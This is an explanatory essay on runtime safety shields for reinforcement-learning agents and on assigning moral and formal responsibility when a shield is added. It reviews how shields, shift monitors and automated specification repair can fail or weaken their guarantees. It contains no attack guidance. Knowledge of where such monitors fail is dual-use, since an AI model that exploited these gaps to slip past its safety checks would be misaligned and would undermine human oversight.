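One task offered a safe road and a more rewarding road with a small risk at every step. After training without a shield, the agent broke the safety rule in 40.1% of episodes, but with the adaptive shield it never did. In another task, the agent collected checkpoints near a gravity well and crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 3.9% with the adaptive shield. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent crashed about as often, in 4.5% of episodes, but earned more than twice the reward.

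The result was worse in a task where an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% limit. The other aircraft's behaviour took a lot of data to learn, so the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule. Caution also made one mediocre route look safer than better ones, because the agent had flown it often enough to narrow its intervals and had hardly tried the others.

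Point estimates failed differently here. In a task where an ant had to get past a predator, the agent with a point-estimate shield hardly left its starting area. The estimates started from a prior that treated all outcomes as equally likely, which presumably overstated how often the ant would slip towards the predator. The two papers suggest that a point estimate can make a shield too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how the designer fills in missing data.

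Recomputing the shield more often didn't reliably help. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 7.0% to 12.9% for the aircraft. Near the gravity well it fell from 8.2% to zero, but the agent also received far less reward.

This method has a weaker guarantee than the robust shield. Only one of its ways of estimating probabilities comes with statistical confidence, and the default is another that needs less data. The shield also doesn't account for risk the agent has already taken. During training, the agent picks a random action 5% of the time, bypassing the shield. That exploration led to better routes in some tasks, but it would be hard to justify for a robot working near people.

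The adaptive shield assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed. It updates its estimates of them as new data arrives, but it never discards old data. Suppose the robot has slipped 200 times in 10,000 attempts on a dry floor, and then 200 times in 1,000 attempts after a leak. The pooled slip rate is 3.6%, although the current rate is 20%.

### Inferring friction while moving

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, address changes in friction, mass or gravity that a robot cannot observe. They first train a set of neural networks whose weighted sums can imitate many dynamics. As the robot moves, a program finds the weights that best fit its recent movements, so the system can adjust to a new floor without retraining.

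The shield then samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. An action passes if its predicted state is far enough from danger to leave a margin for error, which grows when recent predictions have been poor. If no action passes, the shield takes the one with the best score.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

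where δ is the chance that a prediction misses by more than the margin, and ε allows for steps where the shield finds no safe action. They set δ to 2%. Even if ε is zero, that permits 20 violations in a run of 1,000 steps, which may be tolerable for brushing against a cone but not for hitting a person.

The theorem covers any change in friction, as long as the margin still contains the prediction errors as often as claimed. Unfamiliar dynamics could easily break that condition. To test this, Kwon and colleagues trained with parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then added obstacles and used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. Combined with a training method that discourages risky behaviour, the shield kept violations low and rewards high across simulated driving tasks. Most of the six rival methods did worse on one or the other, even though they received the true parameters. With the combined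 method, episodes took about 5% to 45% longer to run. Kwon and colleagues still warn of "false confidence" when the training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

Adapting online can also come too late for the braking robot. The program can only learn that the floor is wet when the robot slips, and at five cells and speed 2, the first slip already makes a crash unavoidable. The shield also usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, while the robot needs three. Online adaptation therefore works best on top of a shield that can keep the robot safe the first time conditions differ from the model.

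### When the robot misreads its state

Now suppose the floor is dry, but the sensor reports seven cells when the wall is five away. At speed 2, the shield looks up the wrong row of the table and permits speed 3, which makes a crash unavoidable.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the single reading with a set of possible states. They use conformal prediction, which works roughly as follows:

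1. Collect calibration examples, each pairing a camera image with the true state.
2. For each example, score how poorly the network rated the true state.
3. Choose a cut-off that, say, 99% of these scores fall below.
4. In use, keep every state whose score for the new image is below the cut-off.

If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the set contains the true state at least 99% of the time. As with Carr and colleagues' shield, an action must be safe in every state in the set. If the set is five, six and seven cells, the braking robot at speed 2 may choose speed 1 or 2, the same choices it has at five cells.

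Sometimes no action is safe in every state the system might be in. An aircraft that might be too far left or too far right of a taxiway's centre line has no safe direction to steer, so the shield leaves it stuck. Scarbro and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot standing in for the aircraft. The conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway than a shield that took the camera's reading as correct. But at higher confidence levels, the sets of possible states grew and the robot was very likely to get stuck.

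The paper proves a safety bound for shields with perfect perception, but not for the conformal shield. The calibration examples don't come from the shielded agent's own runs, so the 99% figure may not hold once the shield starts changing the agent's actions. The paper suggests collecting new examples with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leaves open whether that would yield the guarantee.

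### Different places or a worse sensor

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In the first, the agent behaves differently and so visits different states, but the sensor's error rate in each state stays the same. In the second, which the paper calls deployment shift, the error rates themselves change.

Suppose a distance sensor is wrong 1% of the time far from the wall and 20% of the time near it. If the robot spends 5% of its time near the wall during calibration, the overall error rate is about 2%. After retraining, the robot might spend half its time near the wall, which would raise the overall rate to 10.5% even though the sensor hasn't changed. A conformal guarantee of 98% would then fail unless someone corrected for the shift. Separate error rates for "near" and "far" would still be right, unless something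 changed the sensor's accuracy, such as a dirty lens.

Scarbro and Mangal therefore estimate an interval for every error rate in every state. Their shield starts from a table of the actions allowed in each state for an agent with perfect perception. It tracks every belief (a probability distribution over states) that fits the intervals and the readings so far. It permits an action only if, under every such belief, the table allows it with probability at least β.

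In one example with two states, an action is safe only in the first. After a reading, the probability of the first state is between 54% and 87%. If β is 0.6, the shield blocks the action because 54% is below the 60% threshold.

They prove that, with high confidence, an agent that starts in a safe state stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ,

where γ is the lowest chance that an action allowed by the table keeps the agent in the safe region. The theorem holds however the agent's behaviour changes, because it uses separate error rates for each state. It also covers error rates that drift within their intervals. It fails if a rate leaves its interval or the known dynamics are wrong.

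The bound is weak, though. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. In a taxiing test at that setting, 66% of runs avoided failure.

The table shows taxiing results when Scarbro and Mangal tuned each shield for the fewest failures. The two datasets come from different cameras and networks, so only rows from the same dataset are comparable.

| Perception data | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
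|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | One belief, from point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Aircraft | All beliefs, from intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53.0% |
| Simulated robot | Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2.0% |
| Simulated robot | All beliefs, from intervals | 32% | 46% | 22% |

Intervals led to fewer failures than point estimates but left more runs stuck. The conformal shield failed least often, mainly because it stopped nearly everything. Carr and colleagues' shield did not work with the aircraft data because almost any reading could come from several states that required conflicting actions. None of these shields would be acceptable on a real taxiway without a good fallback for the stuck cases. The interval method was also too slow for two of the four test problems. In one of those, balancing a pole, readings nearly identified the state, and simpler shields already succeeded in 97%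 to 99% of runs.

### Repairing a broken assumption

Intervals don't help when the model's assumptions rule out something that then happens. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) writes out such assumptions so that a program can check and revise them.

They use GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", a fragment of temporal logic whose specifications have the form

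assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system.

Each side of a GR(1) specification can contain conditions on the starting state, rules for every step, and conditions that must recur forever. Computing a controller for such a specification takes time polynomial in the size of the game, whereas computing one for full linear temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

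Their main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and be off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield has no correct action. The "if … then" form does not help, because a specification with a false assumption is satisfied whatever the pump does.

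When a monitor detects a broken assumption, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. A program that learns logical rules weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees.
3. If it can't, the program weakens the guarantees as well, and the tool computes a new shield.

The repaired rule for the mine requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane. To guarantee that the water eventually goes down, the designers also had to assume that the methane repeatedly clears for at least two steps in a row. With repair, the agent satisfied the specification in every test run. An agent whose fixed shield enforced both original rules succeeded throughout training but failed every test where high water and methane coincided.

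A run counts as successful here if it meets the repaired guarantees, so a mine could flood while methane persisted and the run would still be correct under the new rule about pumping. The other test, a version of *Seaquest* where oxygen sometimes ran out twice as fast as assumed, was more reassuring. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen and dropped only the requirements to reach divers at depths that had become too dangerous. Designers should probably specify in advance which guarantees a program may weaken without human approval.

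Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions fit the observed run, that the system can meet the new guarantees, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stricter than before. The theorem holds until the environment violates the repaired assumptions, and it doesn't protect the system at the moment of the first violation, before any repair. If the braking robot slips three cells from the wall and ends up one cell away at speed 2, no new shield can prevent the crash, so the only repair that satisfies the theorem weakens the rule against crashing.

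### Noticing the change in time

A single step can show that the model left out a possibility, such as methane appearing while the water is high, but a changed probability takes longer to detect. Suppose an alarm goes off when the robot slips at least seven times in 100 braking attempts. At the normal slip rate of 2%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.4%. If the slip rate triples to 6%, the alarm still fails to go off about 61% of the time.

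In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured similar delays in software that answers a request only when a classifier seems reliable enough. They didn't test robots, but the statistical problem is much the same. In one experiment, they turned some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors without changing the mix of inputs, much as a dirty lens makes familiar scenes harder to read. When they changed 2.5% of these answers, a monitor that checked the true answers for 5% of the traffic detected the shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

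When 5% of the answers changed, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision, the share of served answers that were correct, to 91.3%, but the system could then serve only 51.7% of requests. When 10% changed, the procedure could not certify any setting, so the system served nothing.

A change in the mix of requests, like the bolder robot spending more time near the wall, was easier to correct. When the share of requests outside the classifier's scope rose to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data by the exact new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, with 45.5% of requests served. When Priye and colleagues had to estimate the proportions, the system served 68.7% of requests but reached only 86.7% precision.

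Fresh calibration also needs much more data when the true error rate is close to the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that certifying 50 groups of requests at 90% precision, with an 80% chance of success for each, takes 450 served examples per group if the true error rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%.

A designer who expects wet floors would therefore do better to measure the slip rate on a wet floor beforehand than to rely on an alarm. If that rate is 20%, a shield that assumes it and has a 5% limit lets the robot keep speed 2 only from seven cells away, compared with four if the shield could assume a 2% rate. The robot would be slower on dry days too, but its guarantee would still hold when the floor got wet.

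## How adding a shield changes who is responsible

In the original corridor, nobody was responsible for a collision because neither robot could have ensured a pass by itself. Suppose a designer adds a shield, S. The robots still pick their sides at the same time, but before they move, S detects both choices and can reverse A's swerve.

| Robots' choices | S leaves A alone | S reverses A |
|---|---|---|
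| Both left or both right | pass | collision |
| One left, one right | collision | pass |

Whatever the robots choose, S has an action that ensures a pass. If they collide, S could have prevented it, so S is responsible by Naumov and Tao's definition and the gap for collisions disappears. This result is only about who could have prevented the harm. S is software, and whether the people who built it take on its responsibility is a separate question.

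S must also have had that power at the time. If the cable between S and A's motors had come loose, S could not have reversed anything, and again no agent would be responsible for a collision.

### The power to force either outcome

Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a decision point if it could force either outcome from there. They prove that a system is gap-free exactly when every path from root to leaf passes through a point where some agent is a dictator. They call such a system an elected dictatorship because the agents' earlier moves in effect choose who decides. The corridor with S is an example, because S can force a pass or a collision after any pair of choices.

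In one half of the proof, the path contains a dictator. That agent could have forced the opposite of what happened, so it is responsible.

The other half of the argument concerns a path with no dictator. If no agent could force an outcome at any decision point on the path, nobody is responsible for its outcome. Otherwise, there is a first point where some agent A can force an outcome. Suppose A can force a pass there but not a collision. No other agent can force a collision from that point, because A could stop it. If A follows a strategy that forces a pass, the run can always continue without giving A the power to force a collision, since otherwise A would have had that power already. The run then ends in a pass that nobody could have prevented, so the system has a gap.

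A dictator can be responsible for a decision it leaves to others. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can either decide a question or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is ever responsible for the result, because none can secure it alone, but the dean is responsible even when the committee decides. S is in much the same position when it lets the robots' choices stand.

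The theorem covers only systems with two possible outcomes. With three, an agent may be able to prevent each outcome without being able to force any of them, and the system can then be gap-free without a dictator.

Safety doesn't require a dictator either. Suppose S may reverse A only when the robots have picked mismatched sides. S can then prevent every collision. If both robots go left, they pass, and nobody could have forced a collision. No agent is responsible for that pass, so the system is not gap-free, but nobody needs to answer for a safe pass. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines responsibility for harmful outcomes only, so an agent is responsible if it could have prevented the harm.

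### One responsible agent or two

Mohsen and Naumov also ask how many agents can be responsible for the same harm. In their main example, six factories take turns dumping waste into three lakes. Each factory borders two lakes and must dump into one. The fish in a lake die if all four factories on its shore dump there. Suppose one AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can save all the fish by spreading its three loads evenly, so both are responsible if any fish die. Mohsen and Naumov see this as protection against a single faulty or rogue agent.

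They give an algorithm for finding the largest number of agents that a designer can make responsible for every harm. It applies when agents move one at a time, and it ranks decision points by working backwards:

- Give rank 0 to every harmful outcome and every point from which harm is inevitable.
- Give rank 1 to every unranked point with a move that leads to rank 0. Then add any point whose moves all lead to points that already have a rank, and repeat until no more qualify.
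- Find ranks 2, 3 and so on in the same way, until no new points qualify.

The answer is the rank of the starting point. If that rank is 2, the designer can give one agent all the decisions of rank 1 and another agent all those of rank 2. No single move can lower the rank by more than one, so a run that ends in harm must pass through both ranks. Each agent could have refused the move that lowered the rank it controlled. The algorithm runs in polynomial time.

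In a corridor with a give-way rule, A swerves, B watches and then swerves, and S acts last. If S may act only on a mismatch, the points where S decides have rank 1. B's points have rank 2, because B can either create a mismatch or ensure a pass. The starting point also has rank 2, and both B and S are responsible for any collision.

If S may reverse A at any time, the starting point has only rank 1. B can no longer ensure a pass by matching A, because S could then reverse A and cause a collision. The extra power makes S the only responsible agent. A designer who wants two agents to be responsible for preventing collisions should therefore let S correct only mismatches.

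Adding a second agent with the power to prevent a crash is probably worthwhile, even though it makes blame harder to assign if a crash still happens. Some researchers would prefer a single responsible agent. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) treats shared responsibility as a problem and proves that any system free of it must be an elected dictatorship.

### Measuring the shift with Shapley values

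The Shapley value divides responsibility into shares. Call a coalition of agents winning if its members can guarantee a pass whatever the other agents do. Now let the agents join a coalition one at a time, in random order. At some point a new arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and that agent gets the credit. An agent's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit:

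φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i) ],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and v is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one.

Without S, only A and B together can guarantee a pass. Whichever robot arrives second gets the credit, so each has a share of 1/2.

If S may act only on mismatched choices, S wins alone, and so do A and B together. The three can arrive in six orders. S gets the credit in the four orders where it arrives first or second. In the other two, S arrives last, and the credit goes to whichever robot arrived second. S therefore has 2/3 of the credit, and A and B have 1/6 each.

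If S can reverse A at any time, A and B together can't guarantee a pass, and S gets the credit in every order.

| Corridor | Smallest winning coalitions | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | A with B | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| S may act only on a mismatch | S alone; A with B | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| S may reverse A at any time | S alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B watches A first, and S may act only on a mismatch | B alone; S alone | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
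| S may reverse A at any time but can't detect B's choice | B with S | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The shares can't show whether the system has a responsibility gap. In the corridor where B watches A, B and S have 1/2 each, and either alone could have prevented any collision. When S can't detect B's choice, their shares are the same, but neither can guarantee a pass without the other.

### Before and after a collision

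Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, apply the Shapley value to three kinds of responsibility:

- Forward responsibility concerns the system as a whole. A coalition has it if it can guarantee from the start that the harm never happens, and no smaller part of it can. The shares in the table are of this kind.
- Strategic backward responsibility concerns one run that ended in harm. A coalition has it if, at some point in that run, it had a strategy that would certainly have avoided the harm, given what its members knew.
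- Causal backward responsibility also concerns one run, but it keeps the other agents' strategies as they were. A coalition has it if a change in its own strategy would have avoided the harm.

In both backward kinds, too, only the smallest coalitions count.

An agent's forward and strategic backward shares of responsibility can differ. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a second gun, which is already loaded. Guard 3 decides last and knows what the others did. Guard 3 can guarantee the prisoner's survival only with the help of one of the others, and has a forward share of 2/3. Suppose guard 1 loads the first gun, guard 2 doesn't fire it, and guard 3 fires the second. By the time guard 3 chooses, nobody else can kill the prisoner, so guard 3 has the whole strategic backward share.

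Baier and colleagues prove that, if agents remember their own past moves and observations, a coalition is forward responsible exactly when it meets two conditions. It must contain a strategically backward responsible coalition for every run that ends in harm, and no smaller part of it may do so for every such run. A designer can therefore find out before deployment which coalitions will always include members who could have prevented the harm.

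Causal shares also depend on what S would have done in other situations. Suppose A goes left and B goes right, S doesn't reverse A's choice although it could, and the robots collide. If a fault stops S from ever intervening, A, B or S could have avoided the collision by acting differently, so each has a causal share of 1/3. If instead a programmer got S's rule backwards, so that S reverses A's choice only when the two choices match, the robots would have collided whichever sides they picked, and S has the whole share. Both collisions leave the same record of actions, so an investigator has to examine S's program to tell them apart.

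Later work adds actions that may fail. In an example from *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither driver brakes. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. The first driver's share of the responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to nobody, because the cars would still have crashed with that probability if both drivers had braked.

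The same calculation applies to an unreliable shield. Suppose S may act only when A and B pick different sides, and its reversals work 90% of the time. If they pick different sides and S does not attempt a reversal, S's share of the responsibility is 0.30 and each robot's is 0.35. If reversals always worked, each share would be 1/3. The robots keep more responsibility when S is less able to prevent the collision.

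Computing these shares can take a lot of computation. Baier, Funke and Majumdar show that checking whether one coalition is responsible takes polynomial time, but the number of coalitions doubles with each extra agent. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility among the states of a system instead of its agents. Its method takes one failed run and calculates which states could have changed the result by leading somewhere else. For a safety property, this takes polynomial time if the analyst assumes that the states outside the run would have helped to avoid the failure, but it is much harder if the analyst assumes that they would have hindered this. The paper uses the method to locate an error in the model of a medical laboratory, and the method could probably help to find the step at which a shield should have acted.

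### When the shield cannot see the other robot

Suppose a dirty camera keeps S from seeing which side B has picked. S knows that A has picked left and can still reverse it. If B has also picked left, S should do nothing, and if B has picked right, S should reverse A. One of those actions will work, so by the simple definition S is responsible for any collision.

But S doesn't know which one, so it is not responsible under Naumov and Tao's stricter requirement for cases like drawing straws. Neither robot could have ensured a pass, so there is again a responsibility gap.

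A designer can close it again by letting S stop A, as in the stopping corridor. This would not require replacing the camera, and it would give S a known strategy for preventing every collision.

This shield, S, knows how to ensure a pass. It could also force a collision, but it doesn't know which action would do so, so it is still not a full dictator. Naumov and Tao call such an agent a semi-epistemic dictator. When agents have incomplete information, every gap-free system must have such a dictator on each path, but having one on each path doesn't guarantee that a system is gap-free. Here the remaining gap affects only safe passes.

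### When the shield never acts

All these definitions except the causal one rest on the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. People seem to appeal to it when they make everyday excuses such as "I had no choice", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) observes. Frankfurt rejected the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969).

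In Frankfurt's best-known example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black will step in, by hypnosis or by manipulating Jones's brain, only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did.

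An idle shield can have the same effect as Black. In a version of the give-way corridor, S may reverse A at any time but has the backwards rule, so it reverses A only when the choices match. A swerves left. B sees this and swerves right anyway, S does nothing, and they collide. Without S, B would have been responsible, because it could have avoided the collision by going left. With S installed, if B had gone left, S would have reversed A and they would still have collided. By the counterfactual definition, B is therefore not responsible, even though it did just what it would have done without S.

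Even a correctly programmed S relieves B of responsibility if it can reverse A at any time, because the counterfactual definition counts everything S could have done, including things its program would never do. S is still responsible for the collision, so there is no responsibility gap, but it seems wrong for B to lose responsibility because of a power S didn't use. Allowing S to intervene only when A and B don't match avoids this, since B can then ensure a pass by matching A.

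Frankfurt's argument also applies to credit. If the robots choose matching sides while a working shield is ready to intervene, they could not have collided. On Frankfurt's view, they deserve as much credit as they would have without the shield.

Some philosophers reject the example, commonly replying that Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. Jones could have given a different sign, so he had an alternative, though a small one. The course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this reply the flicker of freedom. Similarly, B could have gone left, and then S would have caused the collision. B could not have prevented a collision, but it could have prevented one that began with its own swerve.

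A designer could adopt this reply by defining the harm more narrowly, but Mohsen and Naumov explain why that is risky. In their factory example, they count fish deaths in any lake as the harm, because if only one particular lake counted, a factory could avoid the harm by poisoning another.

*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects Frankfurt's argument more directly, maintaining that such stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense principle. Its author might be expected to welcome the argument as a compatibilist, someone who believes that free will can exist even if earlier events determine everything we do.

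The give-way example suggests that the counterfactual definition, though useful in design, is a poor way to decide which components to excuse after a crash.

### Causing harm without being able to prevent it

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a definition that holds Jones responsible. It has two conditions:

- The agent's action caused the outcome.
- By the agent's own estimate, some other action would have made the outcome less likely. Alternatively, another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

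Roughly, an action is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such steps. There must also be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome through the same chain.

In Beckers's version of Frankfurt's case, Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, Black would have manipulated him into shooting Smith. The poisoning is a cause of Smith's death because not poisoning him would have led to it by a different chain of events, through Black and the gun. Jones is responsible because he caused the death and believed that Smith would live if he didn't poison him.

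Under Beckers's definition, B can be responsible in the same way, but this depends on the causal model. If the model treats "B swerves into A" and "S steers A into B" as separate events, B's swerve counts as a cause, because going right caused the collision through one event and going left would have caused it through the other. A cruder model might include only which side each robot ended up on. Both of B's options would then lead to a collision through the same chain, and B's swerve would not count as a cause. Anyone using this definition after an accident would have to justify the model's level of detail.

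The condition about estimates separates cases that the counterfactual definition treats alike. Suppose A has gone left, and S can't detect B's choice but estimates a 90% chance that B has gone left too. If S leaves A alone and there is a collision because B went right, S isn't responsible, since it took the safer option. If S reverses A and causes a collision, it is responsible. Because Naumov and Tao require a known strategy, S would not be responsible in either case under their definition.

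This condition can also leave nobody responsible. If the robots choose simultaneously and each estimates that the other is equally likely to go either way, neither can lower its estimated risk of a collision, so neither is responsible for the collision they both cause.

Adding a shield can have the same effect. Suppose B doesn't match A because it is certain that S will correct any mismatch, and S then fails. B caused the collision, but it isn't responsible, because by its own estimate neither swerve carried any risk. The formal definition uses the agent's estimate even if it was careless. Beckers's alternative clause doesn't make B responsible either, because it was meant for agents who expect the harm to happen anyway, such as members of a firing squad. A designer should probably not let an agent's confidence in its shield count as an excuse. Beckers sets aside responsibilities that come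 with a role, such as a captain's for a ship, but this case may need one.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

Even when nobody is responsible for a collision, somebody may be responsible for that gap in responsibility. Shi develops this idea with the Montana clemency procedure. In 2014, when a prisoner named Barry Beach was seeking clemency, legislators introduced a bill to let the governor grant it without the board's consent. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency, nobody would have been counterfactually responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The legislature would have been responsible for the gap, because passing the bill would have made the governor responsible for the result. So would the board, as in the death-row case. The bill's supporters won a vote in the state House in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

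Shi proves that even when agents act more than once, somebody is always responsible at some level, provided that the agents move one at a time and the outcome was avoidable. The levels may have to go up to one less than the number of possible outcomes. Working out how many levels a system needs can also be hard. For agents that each act once, Jiang and Naumov show that deciding whether *d* levels are enough is Π_{2d+1}-complete, so each extra level adds two alternations between "for all" and "there exists".

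In the original corridor, neither robot is responsible for the gap. In another version, an operator decides beforehand whether to switch S on. If S is on, it is responsible for any collision. If the operator leaves S off and the robots collide, nobody is responsible for the collision, but the operator is responsible for the gap.

This assumes that S is an agent that might fail to act, so the operator could not have guaranteed a pass by switching S on. If S is a reliable tool that always corrects a mismatch, the operator could have guaranteed a pass and is directly responsible for the collision. Shi compares designers of autonomous agents to guardians of young children, who may have secondary responsibility for what the children do. This comparison applies to S only if S counts as an agent.

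## Whether responsibility passes to the people who build the shield

S isn't an agent in the sense that matters for blame, since it can't explain why it left A alone, or regret doing so. The people who built S are the obvious candidates to answer for a collision, and the argument for choosing them has four premises:

- The shield could have prevented the harm.
- A shield is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear the responsibility itself.
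- Its designers fixed its behaviour in advance, so they controlled it and could foresee how it would fail.
- People are responsible for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented.

If all four are true, the designers are responsible. Adding a shield to a learned agent would then close a moral gap as well as a formal one, by moving responsibility to people who can bear it.

### Why a shield is easier to answer for than a learned agent

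The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for autonomous machines in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns its own behaviour, nobody has enough control over its actions to take responsibility for them. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes causal control over what a system can do from epistemic control, which requires understanding how it will behave. Engineers who give a car the ability to overtake have causal control over that behaviour, but they lack epistemic control if they can't work out when or why the car will do it.

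Engineers of conventional systems largely keep both kinds of control. Porter and colleagues add that if a system's behaviour is understandable in principle, the person whose job is to analyse it has a duty to understand it.

By this standard, a shield computed from a specification and an environment model is a conventional system, even when it guards a neural network. The braking robot's table, for example, is enough to work out where a single slip would make a crash unavoidable. Nobody could draw up a similar list of failures for the network, so Matthias's reason for a responsibility gap applies much less to the shield than to the agent.

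It still applies to any part of the shield that is itself learned, such as a network that rates manoeuvres or processes camera images. Even a simple written rule can have effects its author did not foresee. Porter and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system with a cap on how much exercise it may recommend. The cap prevents some dangerous advice, but might also block unusual advice that would have been safer for a particular patient.

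Some philosophers deny that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to cover new technologies. Another reply to Matthias is that makers who can't predict what their machine will do usually know this and deploy it anyway. This reply has some force because even researchers who accept the gap agree that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

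If these critics are right, the agent's makers were responsible all along, and there was no responsibility gap for the shield to close. The shield's designers would still be responsible for their own work, because that responsibility depends on their own control and foresight, not the makers'.

### Where the argument falls short

A shield can prevent harm only if it is switched on, correctly connected and in control early enough. If it takes over when the braking robot is one cell from the wall at speed 2, it can't prevent the crash, and we then have to ask who decided when it should take over.

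A shield can also work as designed and still allow harm. If its designers accept a 5% risk of collision, some collisions may come from actions that the shield correctly permitted. A stricter limit could have blocked those actions, so whoever chose 5% should be able to justify it, though a good justification may mean that they deserve no blame.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, call people answerable for something if others can reasonably ask them to justify it. Whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. Answerability seems the right standard for shield designers, who have to accept some risk whenever absolute safety is impossible.

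The premise that a shield isn't a moral agent is the easiest of the four to defend. Ryan and colleagues hold that AI systems can cause harm but cannot answer for it. Tigard's more flexible view might extend some forms of responsibility to a sophisticated learned agent, but a shield can be as simple as a table of permitted speeds, and holding a table responsible seems to involve nothing more than correcting it.

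The weakest premise is that the designers controlled the shield, because it treats them as a single party. For a warehouse robot, a safety manager might write the rule, a consultant measure the slip rate and a director choose the risk limit. Another firm might supply the distance sensor, and an integrator might connect everything. Even if each did competent work, the system could still fail, for example if the consultant assumed that the shield checks every step but the integrator runs it every second step. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible for it.

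Someone else may also break an assumption the designers stated. Porter and colleagues suggest that engineers may no longer be responsible if they could not reasonably have foreseen and mitigated a later intervention. Wet floors in a warehouse are easy to foresee, so a designer who mentions the need for a dry floor only in an appendix has probably not done enough. But suppose the designer warns the operator clearly and fits a moisture sensor that stops the robot on a wet floor. If the operator then covers the sensor to keep deliveries moving, most of the blame belongs to the operator.

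Finally, someone trained the agent and chose to use a policy that needed blocking. The Shapley shares in the previous section always add up to the same total, so when S's share grows, the robots' combined share shrinks. Moral responsibility need not work that way, since two people can both be fully to blame for the same harm. The designers of a shield therefore take on new responsibilities, but this doesn't necessarily reduce those of the agent's trainer.

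### Who answers for five kinds of failure

Responsibility can also fall on a human operator who has much less control than the designers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. Researchers at York use a similar term, "liability sink", for an operator who takes the blame for outputs they didn't create and may not have understood well enough to correct.

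To avoid this, investigators need to know what went wrong and whose job it was to prevent it. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, separate three problems:

- A semantic gap is a difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires.
- A responsibility gap arises when people help to cause harm but lack the control or knowledge needed to deserve blame for it.
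- A liability gap arises when the victim bears the loss because nobody is legally liable to pay compensation.

They trace all three gaps to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A shield mainly helps with the complexity of the system, because people can inspect it even if they can't understand the agent. The environment is as complex as before, and somebody still has to turn intentions into a specification.

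A shield might enforce a rule that a car must never cross a solid line. Human drivers sometimes cross one to get around an obstacle, and a car that stops instead may be hit from behind. Burton and colleagues suggest that engineers, lawyers and experienced drivers examine such borderline cases in simulation, compare their judgements with their wider principles, and revise either until the two agree. The makers would then have more control over what the specification requires, and more responsibility for it.

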